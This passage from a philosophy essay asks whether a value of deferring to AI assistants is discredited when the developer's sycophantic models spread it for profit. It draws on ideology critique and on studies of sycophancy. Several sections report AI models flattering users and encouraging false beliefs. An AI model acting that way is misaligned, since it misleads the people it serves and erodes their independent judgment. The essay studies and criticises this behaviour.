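To confirm the revenue mechanism, the critic would need company records showing that the developer kept the first version because people used it more, not because it was faster. She would also need an experiment showing that this version makes people value deference. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users already believe companies make chatbots sycophantic on purpose to keep people using them. Those users may be right, but their suspicion is not evidence of what the companies did.

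If the critic finds all this evidence, she can explain the value by the money it brings in. She would still have to show separately that the value supports illegitimate power.

### How people came to defer

Geuss's most promising version of the genetic mode applies to people who hold a form of consciousness from a motive they couldn't acknowledge. It doesn't fit this case well, because an assistant can influence someone who isn't hiding any motive from herself. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may simply have a robust desire to defer. A woman who says she defers because she is tired of making decisions has acknowledged her motive, and she can keep deferring anyway.

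It may fit some people better. A manager might let an AI assistant choose whom to dismiss and tell himself that this is fairer, when he really wants to avoid feeling responsible. If he admitted that, he might see that he had no good reason to leave the choice to the assistant. One user, in a comment collected in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, writes that people begin to accept an AI's flattery out of loneliness. But the critic would have to find such motives in most of the 74 percent, and she has no reason to expect that.

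She has a better argument if people would value deference whether or not it was wise. Suppose they value it because they have been satisfied with their assistants' advice. Their satisfaction is evidence that deference is wise only if bad advice would have satisfied them less. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports studies in which people rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the models that gave them more, and thought those models less biased. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users gave above-average ratings even to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

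People who have checked an assistant's advice are in a different position. If a shopkeeper has followed its tax advice for six years, and the tax office has audited her returns twice without finding a mistake, she has good evidence that the advice is reliable. She can keep relying on it whatever first led her to try the assistant, but the audits are little evidence of how well it would advise her about her marriage.

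The argument works best against the descriptive belief that assistants judge well. It works less well against the belief that people *ought* to follow them in moral matters, since there may be no independent moral truth for this belief to track. The critic can still ask whether this value conflicts with other things people care about, such as deciding for themselves whom to marry.

If the critic succeeds, people can no longer treat the popularity of deference, or their own satisfaction, as a reason to defer. This leaves open whether they should defer, and some may have other reasons to.

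### Whether the public's acceptance counts

Williams's principle applies when the developer replies that the public accepts what it does. The critic has to show that the developer has power over people, that it cites their acceptance to justify that power, and that the same power produced the acceptance. The developer's reply meets the second condition, but the other two need more argument.

The principle is about coercive power, so it hardly applies if people can easily switch to another assistant or do without one. It applies more strongly if they need the assistant to keep their jobs. The same is true if a government uses the developer's model to decide who gets housing benefit and defends this by saying that most people trust the model's judgment, because someone who disagrees with the decision may lose her home.

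To find out what produced the acceptance, the critic could look at a similar country where the developer's models answer only practical questions. If 30 percent of people value deference there, the models' readiness to give verdicts probably accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. She may not find a country untouched by AI. Fazelpour and Magnani point out that companies also use AI to produce advertising and entertainment, so it can influence people who never talk to an assistant. *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) concludes more generally that ideology critics' old distinction between real conditions and misleading appearance is hard to maintain when algorithms help to produce and interpret a culture. But even without an untouched society, the critic can compare two countries that received different models to see what the difference between the models did.

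The principle is harder to apply if several developers produced the value together. Each could correctly say that people would have come to defer even if its own models had never existed. The critic would then have to treat the developers as a single power, which is easier to defend if they copy one another's methods than if they really compete.

If the principle does apply, the developer can't cite the 74 percent to justify its power. This isn't a criticism of the people who defer. The developer may also have another justification, for instance that its assistants have saved many lives by getting people to see a doctor in time.

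### Parents, schools and newspapers

The developer's defenders could reply that other people shape everyone's values. Parents teach children to share, schools teach them to tolerate people they dislike, and newspapers influence what adults get angry about. Kanwal and Tran mention that Aristotle thought moral education should train people's desires, and that many people accept campaigns that aim to make smoking less attractive. If these influences don't discredit the values they produce, it is not obvious why a chatbot's influence should.

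This is a good reply to a critic who objects to influence as such. Fazelpour and Magnani answer that AI's influence is more personal, less public and controlled by fewer people than older media's. These differences are real, but they don't settle whether AI's influence discredits the values it shapes, because parents also influence their children in private, and a national curriculum may reach every child in a country.

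A more relevant difference may be how the influence affects people's ability to judge it. Good parents expect their children to disagree with them eventually, and a good school teaches pupils to check what their teachers tell them. In the imaginary case, people learn that it is good not to rely on their own judgment, so the more the models influence them, the less likely they are to question that influence. But a developer could train its assistants to give reasons, point out uncertainty and encourage people to check. If people who had used these assistants for years still chose to defer on some subjects, the critic would have much less reason to object. Some parents and churches teach lifelong obedience, and the critic should object to them for the same reason.

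Defenders can also say, and the critic should accept, that a value may be sound whatever its source. If assistants judge better than people which medicines are safe to combine, it is wise to follow them on that subject, even if a company encouraged this for profit. The three modes can show that certain reasons for deference are bad or that it has certain harmful effects, but not that deference itself is bad. To show that, the critic would need evidence of how deference turns out for the people who practise it.

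### If people keep the value after learning where it came from

Suppose researchers tell the public how the models spread the value and how the developer profited. Of the 74 people in every 100 who held the value, 60 keep it. The developer says these people have endorsed it on reflection. The critic says the models influenced people so deeply that telling them about it no longer helps. We would expect people to keep the value if either were right.

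Sharma and colleagues found that many of the users who sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude soon regretted it, but most of those who adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement went on believing them. A person whose message leads to a quarrel can see that something went wrong. Someone with a false belief may get no such sign, so her lack of regret doesn't show that she endorsed the belief after careful thought.

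Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by testing whether the people who keep the value respond to reasons. They could show each of the 60 an accurate record of the assistant's advice on two subjects. Suppose it was right on 90 of 100 disputed questions about medicines, but only half the time when it predicted which couples would be happier apart. People who defer for good reasons should keep deferring about medicines and become more cautious about couples. If someone stays equally willing to defer on both, the reasons they give are probably not why they keep the value.

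Researchers could also ask whether people would defer in the same way to a human adviser with the same record and the same financial interest in being believed. People who say yes are applying a general view about good advice, while those who say no and can't point to a relevant difference may be relying on a habit. This wouldn't prove that a developer caused the habit, since people could also have picked it up from friends.

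How people react to disclosure also depends on what alternatives they have. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, some people who notice that a chatbot is flattering them stop talking with it and use it only for practical tasks. Others may want to stop but no longer feel comfortable making decisions without it. They haven't endorsed deferring to the chatbot, even if they still do it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* therefore recommends reversibility, as well as disclosure and reflective endorsement, when a system greatly influences people's preferences.

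Another problem is that people might ask their assistants whether to keep deferring to assistants. Monti argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots are not proper participants in discussion in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on the norms that guide them. If he is right, asking a chatbot can't replace the free debate Habermas had in mind. Trusting an assistant's opinion of its own judgment would also be circular, just as trusting the instructors in Williams's hierarchy about their own authority was.

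The critic might therefore ask the 60 to spend two months without an assistant, discuss the question with people who disagree, and then answer in secret. If many changed their minds, but similar people who kept their assistants during the same discussions didn't, this would suggest that continued use had been sustaining the value. But people who value deference may think this is an unfair way to judge it, because it takes away a tool they need to judge well. A compromise would be to let them use an assistant to look up facts but not ask it for a verdict.
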